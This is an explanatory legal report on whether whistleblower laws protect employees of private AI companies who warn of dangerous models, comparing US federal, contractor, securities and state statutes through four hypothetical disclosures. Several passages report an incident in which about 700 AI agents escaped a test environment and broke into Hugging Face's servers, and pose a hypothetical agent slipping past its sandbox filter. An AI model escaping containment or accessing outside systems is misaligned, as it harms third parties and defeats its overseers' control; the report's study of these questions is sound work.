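# Public-interest conditions in whistleblower law and the employees of private AI companies

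## What a public-interest condition is, and why AI companies raise the question

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at work, whether to a manager, a public authority or the press. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers for these reports. Few of these laws cover every complaint, and many cover a report only if it has some connection with the public. For example, a law may require that the worker serve the government, or that the report concern a breach of law or a danger to people outside the firm. Such a requirement is a public-interest condition. Legislatures wrote many of these conditions before capable AI systems existed, and the conditions now help determine whether an engineer at a private AI company can warn of a dangerous model without losing her job.

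A worker enforces the protection by bringing a legal claim. A report that the law covers is a protected disclosure, and retaliation is any harm the employer does to the worker because of it, such as dismissal, demotion, or loss of pay or company shares. The worker typically has to show that she made such a report, that the employer then harmed her, and that the report was a reason for the harm. The employer usually answers that it had another reason. Some laws make the company prove this, which helps the worker because the company holds the files. Many laws require only that the worker had a reasonable belief, meaning that a reasonable person in her position could have believed the report, even if she was wrong about the danger.

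Some laws also override confidentiality agreements. Technology companies commonly have staff sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which keeps company information secret, and sometimes a non-disparagement agreement, which bars any criticism of the company. A law can make either one unenforceable against a person who made a protected disclosure. This helps someone the company is already suing much more than a colleague who is still deciding whether to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that sweeping NDAs deter reports even where no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The paper is an opinion piece, and Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange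 Commission, which regulates US securities markets, goes further. Under its Rule 21F-17, imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation, and one case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

### Four places for a public connection

Legislators can attach a public-interest condition to the worker, to the subject of the report, to its recipient or to the worker's motive.

Conditions on the worker usually require a link to the public sector, such as working for the government or for a company with a government contract or grant. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants. An employee of a private AI company falls outside the Act whatever she has found. Requiring a public-sector link makes sense if the aim is to protect public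 money and public administration, but the link is a poor indicator of danger. Where protection depends on a contract, two engineers who make the same finding about the same kind of model can be treated differently because only one works for a company that sells to the Defense Department.

A condition on the subject of a report concerns what the worker says has happened or might happen. Some laws list breaches of law, others name dangers to health or safety, and a few use a general phrase such as "in the public interest" and leave the courts to decide what it means.

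The recipient of a report matters because many laws protect reports to regulators more readily than the same reports to newspapers. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has set up a confidential portal and invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The invitation does not by itself forbid retaliation. Workers need a statute for that, and the statute may cover reports of illegal conduct but not reports of conduct that is unsafe but legal.

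A law can also make protection depend on motive, by requiring good faith or by excluding someone who reported for gain or out of spite. Motives are often mixed, and a safety researcher who resents a missed promotion may still be correct about the model. The main argument against considering motive is that the public gets the same warning either way. The argument for it is that employers want some defence against a worker who reports mainly to avoid being dismissed.

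A worker has to satisfy every condition in a law, so one badly placed condition can deny protection to someone who meets all the others. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, a phrase that sets how serious and how concrete the danger must be. An AI engineer's warning could well meet that standard, but the Act doesn't protect her if she works for a private company.

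### Breach-based and danger-based laws

A breach-based law protects only reports of suspected violations of law, while a danger-based law protects reports of a danger to the public whether or not anyone has broken a law.

The reach of a breach-based law depends on what other laws require. Suppose a company releases a model without checking whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. If no statute requires the check, an employee who reports the omission has no violation to point to. If the legislature later requires it, the same report would be a protected disclosure, even though the whistleblower law has not changed. A breach-based law may work tolerably well in an industry with many safety rules, because most serious dangers there will involve a violation. It works worst in a new industry, where the rules come after the first accidents.

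Danger-based laws avoid that dependence, but someone has to judge how much danger is enough. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the American wording is well tested, because federal law has used it for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

Employers, however, can fairly object that a statute tells them in advance what counts as a breach, whereas competent researchers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and at AI companies they do so constantly. In an October 2026 statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI described its internal safety debates as daily and often highly critical. If every contribution to such a debate were a protected disclosure, the company could face a claim whenever it dismissed a member of a safety team. A law that protects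 disclosures about danger therefore needs some threshold, and most of the disagreement is about where to set it.

### Why frontier AI strains these conditions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Several laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. These companies are private employers, so their staff have no public-sector link unless a government contract supplies one. Many of the harms that worry staff are not illegal, at least for now. Staff also know a great deal that regulators do not.

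Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he wrote of losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). OpenAI's exit papers contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the papers, as saying that they barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the non-disclosure agreement existed would violate it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which according to Sayidali and colleagues put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned.

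Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. OpenAI then said it would drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Sayidali and colleagues attribute this change to press coverage and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. A retaliation claim is indeed a poor fit for his case, because the law forbids punishing someone for a report, while the agreement was meant to prevent disclosure by paying him not to make one. Payment in shares adds to the pressure, since employees of these companies can often sell their shares only through sales that the company controls.

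In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. These risks ranged from manipulation and misinformation to the loss of control over autonomous AI systems. The signatories also wrote that the companies had knowledge others lacked about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how large the various risks were, and had only weak duties to share it with governments.

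The last point is now slightly out of date. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish reports on their models and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. But the companies write those reports themselves, and an insider is still the person most likely to notice an omission.

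The letter's four principles were requests to the companies and had no statutory force. The signatories asked companies to end agreements that bar criticism over risk, and to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked for a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly as long as they protect trade secrets. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, and accepted that workers should first try the anonymous channel where an adequate one exists. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous.

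Advocacy groups have since made the same argument. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published extracts from a letter in which 22 organisations backed his AI whistleblower bill. The organisations wrote that employees and industry insiders, rather than regulators, had consistently been among the first to give warnings, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

Two more recent disputes at OpenAI show how much can remain unsettled when a worker says that a company punished her for speaking. In January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for using its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed a plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarises. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI says she discriminated against a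 male employee on grounds of sex, and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". No public evidence settles which account is right. Even if a court found that OpenAI dismissed her for her objection, she would still need a law that covers the subject of that objection, and a plan to offer adult content may break no law.

The other dispute is about who received the information. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He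 added that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. The fullest account, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, says the company suspected a leak of its model designs to an outside researcher. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Wang said that OpenAI gave her a different reason, her access to an executive's email.

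METR is a private body, so a law that protects only reports to public authorities would not cover any warning Korbak might have given it. Some laws and courts also give less protection to duty speech, meaning reports a worker makes as part of her ordinary job, and this includes nearly every warning a safety tester gives.

### The four test disclosures

Four hypothetical whistleblower reports, A to D, provide a common basis for comparing laws. In each, the whistleblower works for a private frontier developer and reasonably believes what she reports. The examples don't specify whether the company has a government contract or whom she tells, because the outcome under some laws depends on those facts.

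Disclosure A closely resembles a real event. In July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that around 700 agents took part. OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine internal records of the incident, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that their findings helped show its scale.

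In A, an engineer warns that an agent under test could reach computer systems outside the company. It has not reached any yet, and nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider nearly the same case, in which the engineer reports to a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current US law would protect her. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* calls the agents' hacks "potentially illegal", and an engineer who reported the break-in afterwards could perhaps point to a suspected violation of computer-crime law, if the company is legally responsible for what its agents do. A breach-based law might then protect her after the harm had happened but not in the weeks before, when a warning could have prevented it.

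In disclosure B, an employee reports that the company skipped tests it had promised in its published safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework; elsewhere a company may publish one by choice. B may therefore describe a violation of statute or only a broken promise, depending on the place. It may also describe no danger, since the skipped tests might have found nothing wrong. This makes B a hard case for danger-based laws, as A is for breach-based ones.

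In disclosure C an employee reports that a product is harming individual users, such as minors whose mental illness a chatbot makes worse. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer made a similar report, telling both the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the Copilot Designer image generator was producing graphic and violent content (Cortese, Hong and Lin, *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, 2025). Such harm can be serious and well documented and still fall far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

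Disclosure D is a researcher's complaint that the company cut her bonus in breach of her contract. If she is right, contract law already gives her a remedy, and nobody outside the company is worse off. (If the company had cut the bonus because she had earlier given a warning like A, the cut would be retaliation, but that is not the case in D.) Legislators generally write public-interest conditions to exclude complaints like hers. Yet D reports a breach of a legal obligation and A does not, so a law that requires only such a breach could protect the complaint about the bonus but not the warning about the agent.

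## United States: protection tied to government employment and government contracts

Since 1978, federal law in the United States has protected some warnings of danger even when no one has broken a law. The engineer in disclosure A needs that kind of protection, but Congress gave it to government employees, and later to employees of companies that the government pays. Her protection therefore depends on whether the government is one of her employer's customers.

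### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The 1978 protections were part of a general civil service reform, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) quotes the Act's sponsor, Senator Carl Levin, who recommended it as a way to cut the government's costs and make it work better. He cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which 70 per cent of the federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it.

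The main provision, section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, protects a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a breach of law, gross mismanagement, serious waste of public money, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who reports such a danger does not also have to identify a violation of law. She can report orally or in writing, and her motive cannot disqualify her from protection. Unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids it, she can also take the information to a newspaper.

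The Act gives slightly less protection to duty speech. An employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must show that the agency acted in reprisal for her report, whereas other employees need only show that the report contributed to the agency's decision. A government scientist who tests AI models might have to meet the stricter standard if a court regards looking for dangerous capabilities as investigating wrongdoing.

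None of this helps the staff of a private AI company. The Act covers employees, former employees and applicants in the executive branch, and it restrains only government officials with authority over personnel. Even the test of reasonable belief is written for public employers, since a disinterested observer must be able to conclude that "the actions of the Government" are evidence of the danger. All four test disclosures therefore fail regardless of their content. Read literally, the same phrase might also require a federal scientist who warns about a company's model to connect the danger to something the government did, such as approving the model for official use.

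### When a danger is "substantial and specific"

The statutes on government contractors use the Act's wording, New York's labour law uses nearly the same words, and a bill in Congress would extend the wording to AI workers. Most of the wording's meaning comes from cases about federal employees, especially the long dispute between Teresa Chambers and the Department of the Interior.

Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and some highways around Washington. In 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force lacked the money and officers to keep the public safe. The department put her on leave and removed her the following year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first treated her statements as a policy disagreement, which the Act would protect only if no reasonable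 person could defend the policy she criticised.

The Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions, rejected this approach in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). It held that the Board had borrowed its test from claims of gross mismanagement, and that a warning of danger must be treated separately even when it also criticizes policy. This part of the case may matter more to AI researchers than the better-known factors that follow from it, because competent people disagree about whether to release a model, and under the Board's test that disagreement would have defeated nearly every warning.

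However, the court did not protect every complaint about safety. It quoted a 1978 Senate report that contrasts specific complaints with general ones. In the report's examples, the law protects a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but a complaint by an Environmental Protection Agency employee that the agency is not doing enough for the environment is too general to be protected.

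When the dispute returned to the Federal Circuit in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious the consequences would be. Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the Act protected this statement because accidents are a serious danger, they had already increased, and she had identified the cause. Her experience in public safety also helped show that her belief was reasonable. The court held that her remark about asking for $8 million more in funding was not protected, because a budget figure does not reveal a danger. It did not rule on her broader complaint that she had too few officers to protect the city's green spaces. In its own *Chambers v. Department of the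 Interior* decision, the Merit Systems Protection Board later ordered the department to cancel her removal.

The strength of a forecast about an AI system varies by factor. On likelihood, the 2008 opinion denies protection if harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions". An engineer who says that AI agents might one day escape human control is in much the same position as the employee at the environmental agency. If she has logs showing that a particular agent found an open network route and tried to use it, her position is closer to the reactor engineer's. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also helps her, because a disinterested observer now knows that agents under test have reached outside computers.

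Small probabilities are a harder problem. Suppose a researcher believes that releasing a model carries a 2 per cent chance of mass casualties. The court's language about improbable conditions counts against her, even if she has excellent reasons for the estimate and most people would want to hear about it.

Long-range forecasts are also less likely to be protected. Under the 2008 opinion, a warning has a better chance if the harm is immediate or near, and the opinion repeats an earlier holding that the Act does not protect disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". The 2010 opinion is somewhat looser, and under it the harm should be likely "in the reasonably foreseeable future". The engineer in A should meet either standard, because the company is running the agent now. A colleague who warns about models her company will probably train in three years would struggle to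 meet them, even if she is right that the decisions that matter are being made today.

Forecasts of harm from AI are strongest on gravity, but a severe outcome may not make up for weakness on the other factors. The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. The 2008 opinion connects gravity with whether the danger is substantial, and likelihood and timing with whether it is specific. The court calls its factors guides, so a judge might accept a lower probability where millions of lives are at stake, but neither *Chambers* opinion does so.

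The harm need not have happened yet. The Federal Circuit cites a case in which the Board protected a designer of body armour for the Army who reported that the mines soldiers faced were far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design against. Many findings by AI safety testers are similar, in that the company built a safeguard against a weak attack and stronger attacks are available. A tester who can name the safeguard, the attack and the likely victims has a reasonable case under this standard.

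### Employees of government contractors

Two other statutes extend the standard to private companies. 41 U.S.C. § 4712 applies to federal contractors generally, while 10 U.S.C. § 4701 applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. As worded, neither statute requires the employee to work on the government contract personally.

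The protected subjects resemble those in the Whistleblower Protection Act, except that mismanagement must be of a federal contract or grant, waste must be of federal funds, and a violation of law must be "related to a Federal contract" or grant. The wording on danger has no such qualifier. Title 10 separates danger from the contract-related subjects more clearly, listing those subjects in two subparagraphs and danger in a third.

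The question matters a great deal to an AI company because most of the dangers its employees find will have nothing to do with a particular government contract. An engineer can argue that Congress attached a contract requirement to every neighbouring item in the list but not to the item about danger, and courts ordinarily assume that such differences are deliberate. Her employer can answer that the statutes exist to protect public money and the performance of public contracts, and that it would be odd if one software sale to a federal agency protected every employee of a large company who warned about any of its products. The complaint procedure gives the employer some support. Under Title 41 a worker complains to the inspector general, or internal watchdog, "of the executive agency involved", and it is not obvious which agency is involved when the danger concerns none of them.

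The decided cases leave the question open. In *Ficarra v. SourceAmerica* (2020), an employee had told his superiors that the company was underreporting its profits on commercial contracts with non-government customers. A federal court in Virginia held that neither statute protected the report. In *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services*, an employee had reported that a drunken co-worker shoved her at a bar in the US embassy compound in Baghdad. The court held that the violation must relate to a Defense Department contract, and dismissed her claim. Ficarra's report was about money, the Kappouta ruling interprets the subparagraph on violations, and neither case involved danger to the public. On the text alone, the engineer has the better argument, but relying on it would be a real risk.

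If she overcomes that obstacle, she must still show that the danger is substantial and specific. Practitioners writing in the National Law Review apply the *Chambers* factors to contractor cases too.

The list of permitted recipients is much narrower than under the Whistleblower Protection Act. It has seven entries:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
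- the Government Accountability Office
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing the contract or grant
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose responsibilities include investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

The list of recipients does not include newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. Nor does it include a government scientist who studies AI risk, unless she oversees the contract or fits another entry. Inside the company, a report to the head of security probably counts, but a report to the research lead who runs the model's training may not, because managing a research project is different from addressing misconduct.

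Neither statute applies to disclosures by employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if the information relates to the agency's activities or was discovered during work under the contract. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, so an AI company's engineer assigned to one of them might have no protection for disclosing what she learns there, even though her employer has a defence contract. Title 41 also creates no new right to disclose classified information.

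Workers covered by the statutes get fairly strong remedies. They have three years to complain to the inspector general. If the agency denies relief, or has not issued an order within 210 days of the complaint, they can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The agency can order the company to reinstate them with back pay and to cover their legal costs. No employment agreement can waive these rights. The U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* notes that federal money may not fund a contract that requires employees to give up their whistleblower rights. A developer that used sweeping exit agreements could therefore risk its government business.

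### Which frontier developers hold defence contracts

Four frontier developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the trade publication DefenseScoop, reports that the Pentagon announced new agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, with which it is still in dispute over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models.

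It is therefore uncertain whether Anthropic's staff count as employees of a defence contractor. The company's exclusion from the May agreements does not by itself end the 2025 award, and a contract with a civilian agency, or a subcontract under another company's government work, would bring its staff within Title 41. If Anthropic loses all such business because of an argument over how the armed forces may use one product, its engineers will also lose this protection for warnings about a different product, such as an agent in a test environment.

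Whether an employee is protected may also depend on the type of award and which company receives it. In its notice of OpenAI's 2025 award, the Pentagon named a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, and described the deal as an "other transaction agreement", which the department uses to buy prototypes outside its ordinary procurement rules. A company could argue that such an agreement is not a "contract" under section 4701, or that an engineer on the parent company's payroll does not work for the contractor. Either argument might fail, but the engineer would probably not find out until after she had lost her job.

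Two hypothetical engineers make disclosure A. Each discovers that an agent could get past the filter between its test environment and the internet. Each tells her company's head of security and then a staff member of a Senate committee, and her company dismisses her.

One of the engineers qualifies as a contractor's employee because her company has an ordinary Defense Department contract. Both of the people she told are probably on the list, and she discovered the danger during product testing unrelated to intelligence work. Her detail about the filter helps make the danger specific. If the court accepts that the danger need not concern the contract, and she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The other engineer has no claim under either statute, however good her evidence, because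 her company sells only to businesses and consumers.

The remaining test disclosures give mixed results even at the company with the contract. In B, the skipped tests are a reportable violation only if the promise to run them was part of a federal contract or the law requiring them relates to such a contract. A breach of California's SB 53 would not ordinarily qualify. The employee can report the skipped tests as a danger instead, but then she has to say what harm they would have caught, and she may not know.

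C is stronger because the harm has already happened to identifiable people, and the case law does not require that many people be affected. The Federal Circuit cites a Board decision that protected an Air Force employee who reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing other workers to similar hazards. C could still fail if a court requires a link to the government contract, because a consumer chatbot has so little to do with national defence. D fails because a researcher's employment contract is not a federal contract and her bonus poses no danger to anyone.

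A separate bill, S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29, 2026, could make it a violation to conceal some of these dangers. According to The Vanguard USA, it would require large AI suppliers to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours of any development that presents an acute national security risk. It covers companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defence AI contracts and that also either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. If the bill became law, an engineer who knew that her company had concealed such a risk could report a breach of a rule related to a defence contract, without relying on the disputed reading of the words about danger. The bill mostly addresses insider threats, espionage, theft and sabotage.

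### H.R. 5578

The House of Representatives passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, H.R. 5578, on July 20, 2026, but the bill cannot become law unless the Senate also passes it. The Congressional Record (2026) contains the bill's full text and a short debate in which nobody opposed it. Representative Eric Burlison told the House that an inspector general had found that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward.

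The bill would amend both contractor statutes. It would protect workers who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract or grant. The current text does not mention such refusals. The bill would also expressly cover former employees who made their report before they left. This could matter to a departing AI researcher who still holds company shares.

The bill would also close two gaps in the existing protection. Under current law, a worker cannot waive her rights and remedies, but the statutes do not mention the forum in which she pursues them. The bill would add the forum and state that an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute cannot waive it, so she could insist on going to court. Current law also allows a reprisal ordered by a federal official if the order is a "non-discretionary directive" within the official's authority. The bill would remove that exception. If a Pentagon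 official told an AI supplier to dismiss an engineer for whistleblowing, neither the official nor the supplier could use the order as a defence.

The bill is less clear about whether a danger must relate to a government contract. It would give danger its own clause in Title 41, as Title 10 already does, which strengthens the textual argument that no link is required. But Burlison described the protected subjects on the floor as mismanagement, waste, abuse or danger "related to a contract or grant", and a company's lawyers would certainly quote him. Courts generally give enacted text more weight than a floor speech, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

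H.R. 5578 would expand the whistleblower protection tied to federal contracts and grants, but it would not protect an engineer at an AI developer that has neither.

### Securities law

The main federal statutes that could apply to her employer without a public-sector link cover only reports about the treatment of investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud on shareholders. It has often been read narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recounts that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

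Staff at Google and Meta meet the condition on the employer because they work for listed groups. An engineer at a private developer that supplies a listed company might try to rely on *Lawson*, but she would still need a fraud to report.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and makes them eligible for a reward. It also covers private companies, because they too sell shares to investors. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Act protects workers from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC before it happened. Most people raise the matter with a manager first, so they can lose their jobs before they qualify.

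Under either law, an AI risk counts only if the company has misled investors about it or broken some other securities rule. The engineer's report in A would count if the company had assured investors that its agents could not leave their test environment and she knew that they could. B is the most likely of the four to count, because a company may well tell investors that it follows its published safety framework. C would count if the company hid harm to users that was serious enough to affect its share value, and D almost certainly would not count. The enforcement record also leans toward protecting investors. The Legal 500 describes settled SEC charges against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. The charges concerned false claims to investors, and the SEC did not have to show that an AI system was dangerous.

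In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that the ban on disparaging the company had no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

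The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the Commission's staff about a possible securities violation. They did not have to show that any OpenAI model was unsafe or that the company had deceived an investor. OpenAI's private ownership did not exempt it from the rule. In 2023 the Commission had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards.

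Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the rule for AI companies. The existing rule would let an OpenAI employee tell the Commission that the company had misled investors about the safety of its agents. It would probably not cover her report if she knew only that an agent might access outside computers and the company had told investors nothing about this.

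## United States: general state laws in California, New York and Connecticut

An engineer whose company has no government contract and has not misled its investors must rely on state law. California, New York and Connecticut all protect employees of private companies, even without a public-sector link. In California she must suspect a violation of law. New York also accepts a serious danger to the public, and Connecticut requires that she spoke about a matter of public concern. An AI company with offices in several states could therefore be liable for dismissing an engineer in one state but not for dismissing her colleague in another over the same warning.

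### California: suspected violations of law

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which predates the enactment of SB 53, calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for these companies' employees. The section forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of law, and it forbids company policies that would prevent such reports.

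The section (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code*, 2026) covers an employee's reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, and to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. It also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. A report to the research lead who manages her should therefore count, whereas under the federal contractor statutes it may not. The section applies whether or not reporting such things is part of her job. Its list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

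The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule. Suppose she reports that her company never told the state about a safety incident, when the legal department had sent the notice. If the records she could see showed no notice, she probably had reasonable cause. The standard covers reasonable mistakes about whether a violation occurred, but not reports of conduct the employee knows to be legal.

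The engineer in A is in that position, because she doesn't claim that anyone has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI gives a similar example. Internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting to get past its safeguards), can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make biological weapons. The company releases the model anyway, and a safety tester informs the government. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect the tester unless the release violated a law or regulation.

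California protects some reports of danger where the people at risk are employees. A whistleblower notice from CSU Dominguez Hills, a public university, lists unsafe working conditions and practices among the protected subjects, but only "with reference to employee safety or health". An engineer at a data centre could rely on this protection if she reported a cooling system that might injure technicians, but not if she reported an AI agent that threatens strangers' computers, because that is not a working condition.

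Legislators could fill part of the gap by protecting people who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. A 2025 draft report by California's working group on frontier AI seemed to suggest this. In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected that the rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since a company that had promised nothing could dismiss anyone who warned of a danger. They recommended the federal wording, "substantial and specific danger", as one possible replacement.

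### California's public-policy claim

A dismissed employee in California can also sue for wrongful discharge in breach of public policy, a claim that judges created. A California employer can normally end a contract with no fixed term without giving a reason. In 1959 an appeal court made an exception for a union agent who said his union had dismissed him for refusing to lie to a committee of the state legislature. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980) the state's highest court let an employee seek damages on the ground that his company had dismissed him for refusing to help fix prices.

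In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court of California limited public-policy claims to matters that affect the public. Daniel Foley ran the Los Angeles office of a company that sold computer-based services to businesses. When he learned that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from the supervisor's previous employer, Bank of America, he told a vice president, who told him to forget it. About two months later the company dismissed him. Foley argued that he had a legal duty to pass on the information. The court replied that such a duty served only his employer's private interest, and that a public-policy claim requires a duty that benefits "the public at large".

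Foley's supervisor later pleaded guilty to embezzlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fired Workers’ Right to Sue Limited*. The accuracy of Foley's information made no difference to his public-policy claim, but the court let him continue a separate claim that the company had broken an implied promise not to dismiss him without good cause. In *American Computer Corp. v. Superior Court (Miletic)* (1989), the California Court of Appeal applied the same rule on public-policy claims to an employee who had questioned company officers about suspected embezzlement from the company itself.

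The engineer in A has a stronger case than Foley because her warning would protect strangers. If she had warned only that the agent might delete the company's own code, her position would be much like his. Many warnings at AI companies concern both the company's interests and the public's. For example, weak security around a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, exposes the company to theft and the public to whatever the thief does with the model. Such warnings may still qualify, because the court rejected Foley's claim on the ground that the duty served *only* the employer's interest.

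The source of the policy is a harder problem for the engineer. The court listed employees who disclose "illegal, unethical, or unsafe practices" among those protected by earlier decisions, which sounds like a danger-based rule. But it left open whether the public policy had to come from legislation until *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), which requires a basis in a constitutional or statutory provision. The engineer could cite the laws against breaking into computers and argue that dismissing someone who tried to prevent a break-in defeats their purpose. That argument is reasonable, but she can't know in advance whether a judge will accept it. The Institute for Law & AI makes the same complaint about judge-made protection generally, saying that even lawyers often find it hard to predict.

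### New York: violations or danger

The earlier version of New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*. It protected an employee who disclosed a practice "in violation of law, rule or regulation" only if the violation also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or was health care fraud. An employee who reported serious fraud in another industry generally had no claim, because the fraud put nobody's health at risk. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law had no claim either. A 1989 New York court decision, listed by Leagle, confirmed that a complaint had to allege both the unlawful activity and the danger. The company also had to have actually broken the law; an employee's reasonable belief that it had was not enough.

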